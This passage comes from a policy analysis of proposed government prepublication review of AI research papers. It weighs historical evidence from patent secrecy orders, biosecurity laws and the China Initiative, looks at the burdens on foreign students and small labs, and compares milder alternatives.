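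The size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to AI. Secrecy orders stopped firms from selling their inventions for years, whereas a lab could keep using a method while the agency held the paper. The 14-day review that seems most likely to be upheld in court is also far shorter than those orders. The difference between small and large firms is more likely to carry over, because a small group has fewer other projects to rely on while it waits.

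### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

After the September 11 and anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act, which restricted who could work with certain dangerous pathogens and added many procedures. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) looked for damage to research on anthrax and Ebola by comparing published papers on them with those on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws didn't cover.

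Anthrax and Ebola research both grew after 2002, with more people publishing more papers and more organisations working together. But authors dropped out of these regulated fields at a higher rate than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research, and each paper cost two to five times as much. According to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, a million dollars of funding produced 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and only 3 afterwards. Graber reports in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that the number fell from 14 to 6 for Ebola, with no such change for *Klebsiella*.

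The laws probably don't explain all of the fall in papers per dollar. The government was also greatly increasing biodefence funding at the time, and a field that suddenly gets several times as much money will usually produce fewer papers from each extra dollar. Some of the money probably went on secure laboratories. Funding for *Klebsiella* research did not grow comparably, so it is a poor control for this part of the result.

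These laws regulated microbes and the people who handled them, not manuscripts. Prepublication review wouldn't require AI researchers to buy locked freezers, so it is very unlikely to raise their costs fivefold. A smaller result is more relevant to AI. American collaboration with foreign scientists shrank in anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria, where the new controls should have mattered least. That decline probably reflects researchers' caution more than compliance with the rules, though co-author counts can't prove this.

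### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to counter economic espionage. It openly investigated about 150 academics and charged two dozen of them, often over undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions rather than spying. The department dropped the name in early 2022. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began its own investigations in August 2018, and most studies of the period measure some mixture of the effects of both efforts and of general hostility between the United States and China.

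*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of the NIH investigations. It compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. After 2018, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by 2.1% relative to the second, but citations to those papers fell by 10.1%. The decline was already visible in 2019, before the pandemic.

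The NIH had disclosed investigations of 214 scientists by July 2021. Even if all of them belonged to the first group, they would make up only 0.6% of it, so most of the decline probably came from people nobody had investigated. In interviews, scientists told Jia and colleagues that they had become reluctant to start projects with Chinese partners and had moved to other topics, which made them somewhat less productive.

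The fall in citations may overstate the harm to the research itself. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists in China cited American work less after 2016, and papers by people with Chinese collaborators presumably lost the most citations as a result.

Flynn and colleagues also tracked careers using about 180,000 entries from two sets of public CVs. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8–11% less productive, while researchers in China showed no similar decline. The changes began before the China Initiative and extended to people with no professional ties to China, including probable Chinese-Americans, so Flynn and colleagues attribute them to perceived hostility more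 than to any formal rule. The study is therefore good evidence that fear alone can reduce research, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a single, clearly written rule.

For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, and 84% of the people avoiding grants said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. Xie and colleagues warn that their sample wasn't random and probably exaggerates the harm.

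In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions in 2025, and only ten had moved to Chinese ones. But even a few departures can matter a lot. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models.

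A review of AI papers would apply to everyone and examine research rather than personal ties, so it shouldn't produce the same sense of ethnic suspicion. But it would impose forms, deadlines and penalties for mistakes, which the people avoiding grants mentioned most.

### Who would carry the burden

Foreign nationals do much of the AI research in American universities. In 2024 temporary visa holders earned 58% of US doctorates in computer and information sciences, according to ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* (2025). Across all science and engineering they earned 38%, according to NCSES, the federal statistics centre for science. AAU, an association of leading research universities, puts the international share of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields at 70%. The Economist sampled 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found that about 35% of authors at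 American institutions had a first degree from China, and the same share had one from the United States.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. A review law would give them another reason to stay away, particularly if a held paper lost its fundamental research exclusion and foreign students then needed licences to discuss their own results. A student on a visa who broke the law by mistake could lose the right to stay in the country as well as being fined, so she would probably be more careful than an American and sometimes choose another subject.

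Doctoral students of any nationality need papers to graduate and find jobs, and the three main conferences are on average four months apart. If the law required clearance before a student could submit to a conference, a 14-day review could make her miss the deadline and wait four months for the next one. Congress could avoid most of this delay by letting authors submit confidentially while the agency reads the paper, since NeurIPS takes more than four months to decide on submissions. But then thousands of conference reviewers might see papers that the agency later wanted to hold, and Merkle's cipher paper became public through a single outside reviewer.

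Students can also lose credit for a discovery. If rediscovery takes six months on average and anyone who finds the method publishes it immediately, the chance that somebody else publishes first is about 7% during a 14-day review, 21% during a 44-day review and 86% during a year's hold. The agency could reduce the harm by issuing a dated receipt that students could later use to prove they were first. The receipt would not help a student who needs to show an employer the paper before the review ends.

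Small labs would pay more for each paper because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. In a hypothetical case where a part-time lawyer costs $60,000 a year, a lab that publishes six papers a year would pay $10,000 for each, and a company that publishes 600 would pay $100. A university can spread fixed costs over many departments, but a start-up or an independent researcher can't.

The largest companies would lose least, since they have lawyers and probably leave much of their best work unpublished anyway. Some might gain, because a hold on a university paper also delays competitors who would have used it. Gross points out that incumbents can benefit from compulsory secrecy for this reason.

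### Checking results that nobody can read

Publishing a method lets outsiders check the claims made about it, as Wen and Hall did with Muon. A reviewer who held back a paper like Muon's would have had to rely on the authors' figures or the agency's own tests. If the claimed saving was wrong, the government might have spent months keeping secret a method that hardly worked.

Safety researchers depend on published capabilities work in the same way. To study why a model deceives its users, for example, they need to know how developers train such models. In the life sciences, *Pathogen Security* reports, Casadevall and Relman warned that security rules could hinder research on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable. A safety group with government clearance could read withheld AI papers, but it couldn't publish everything it found, and researchers without clearance couldn't check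 its work.

An exemption for safety papers would therefore solve only part of the problem, because safety researchers could publish their own results but would still lack the capabilities papers they build on. The exemption would also be hard to define, because authors could relabel efficiency work as safety research. Excluding any paper with a measurable gain in capability would prevent this, but it might also exclude many practical safety methods, such as DPO, the preference-training method in Gladstone's plan, which can make models both safer and more useful.

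A better rule might exempt work that can't help train a model, such as reports of a system's failures, and give other safety papers a shorter deadline. If the agency had two days to object to a safety paper, falsely labeling a paper as safety research would speed up its publication by at most 12 days. The agency would still have to read these papers quickly, including any mislabeled ones.

Critics can eventually point to the harm if an agency clears a dangerous paper, but hardly anyone knows a harmless paper exists if the agency withholds it, so officials have a good reason to withhold too much. The rules of the wartime patent programme encouraged this bias. Any one of four agencies could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift an order early, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to "play it safe" and leave orders in force. The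 records of the government's wartime research office list 4,837 orders and only 311 early releases. By contrast, the War Production Board reviewed the 1,700 applications it had recommended for secrecy in 1944, and nearly all were free of secrecy orders by September 1945. Regular reviews of all secrecy orders seem to work much better than waiting for somebody to request a release.

Gross could study these orders only because the government lifted them and kept the records. An AI statute could require the agency to release every held paper after a few years, along with its reasons for holding it, unless a court extended the hold. Outsiders could then count the papers the agency had held without good reason, although the release would come too late to help the authors.

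### How well supporters' replies hold up

A narrow rule would limit the direct costs, since in the base case the screen clears about 95% of papers without specialist review. But studies of the China Initiative period suggest that people respond to what they think might happen to them as well as to what the rule says, and far more scientists changed their behaviour than officials investigated.

Institutions also read rules too broadly. In March 2026, Baptista reported for Reuters, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, announced a policy that would have banned papers from any organisation under US sanctions. NeurIPS later said its handbook had linked to a government tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. It reversed the policy after four days and apologised. By then Chinese professional bodies had called for a boycott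 and withdrawn travel funding, and the effects outlasted the reversal, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). A small university could easily make a similar mistake in applying a test for training efficiency.

So a narrow rule probably also needs to protect authors who make honest mistakes. An author who ran the agency's standard test and kept the result should face no penalty, even if a reviewer later disagreed. This would directly address the fear reported by 84% of the people avoiding grants, but it would also let some careless authors off.

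Automated clearance could also take hours instead of weeks, which would make the delay trivial for most papers. It would reduce paperwork less, since authors would still have to prepare a submission, and it would not help with papers that the software flags, whose authors have the most to fear. Faster clearance might reduce the chilling effect over time if authors saw their colleagues' papers cleared the same day.

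A bolder reply is that review is partly meant to make researchers avoid some projects. If a researcher drops a project because it would bring dangerous AI closer, supporters of a halt get what they wanted without holding any papers. Gross's results give this some support, because the firms that lost the most patents did leave the fields the government considered sensitive. But small firms left while large ones mostly stayed. An AI review with the same pattern would drive universities and start-ups out of capabilities research and leave it to the frontier labs, so it would hardly slow progress at the frontier.

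Avoidance is a clearer loss for supporters who want the United States to stay ahead. Flynn and colleagues found an 8–11% reduction in the output of ethnically Chinese researchers after 2016. If review had the same effect on the 35% of American-based authors with Chinese first degrees, and affected nobody else, American output would fall by about 3–4%. In the earlier model of delay, holding papers slowed outsiders' progress by about 4%. Papers aren't the same as progress, and review might frighten people much less than the events after 2016 did, but a fairly modest chilling effect could still cancel out the advantage over rivals.

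Finally, supporters can point out that life scientists kept publishing under much stricter oversight. The anthrax and Ebola studies show that the number of papers grew, but so did funding, by a great deal. If the laws had caused the entire drop from 17 papers per million dollars to 3, they would have cut the output of a field with a fixed budget by more than 80%. The laws were surely not the only cause, but a university AI group facing review would have no reason to expect a larger budget.

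### What milder measures would cost

Under voluntary notice, authors send the government a copy of a paper when they post it, or a few days earlier if they choose. They have little to fear, since they don't have to delay publication and there is no rule to break. The cryptographers' arrangement of 1981 worked roughly like this and attracted perhaps a quarter of the field's papers. The government would learn about some dangerous results early enough to warn the people at risk, but it couldn't stop a determined author from publishing, and it would hear least from authors who saw no danger in their work.

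A short fixed delay would hold every paper on a listed subject for 30 days, after which the authors would automatically be free to publish. Officials couldn't favour anyone or extend a hold, and authors could plan around the date. If rediscovery took six months on average, the delay per held advance would be about 0.9 months. If the list also covered 90% of the important papers within the country's authority, the average delay over all advances would be just under four days, about the same as for the 14-day review if courts rejected every ban.

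The fixed delay would cause far more waiting than the 14-day review. If the list covered the whole machine learning section of arXiv, about 41,520 papers a year would each wait a month, a total of 3,460 years. Under the review, the 5,425 flagged papers would wait at most 208 years in total. A shorter list would narrow the gap. The government would also have trouble defending a compulsory delay in court when no official had claimed that a particular paper was dangerous.

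Grant conditions would put the burden on people who had agreed to it, and a group that objected could look for other money, though many couldn't find any. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 95% of the academics who still planned to apply for federal grants said they relied on grants to do their research. Researchers who could do without federal money might give it up, and computer science and engineering faculty were already among the most likely to consider avoiding it. A funder could keep more of them by asking only for an early copy and handling lateness as an administrative matter, without the threat of prosecution.
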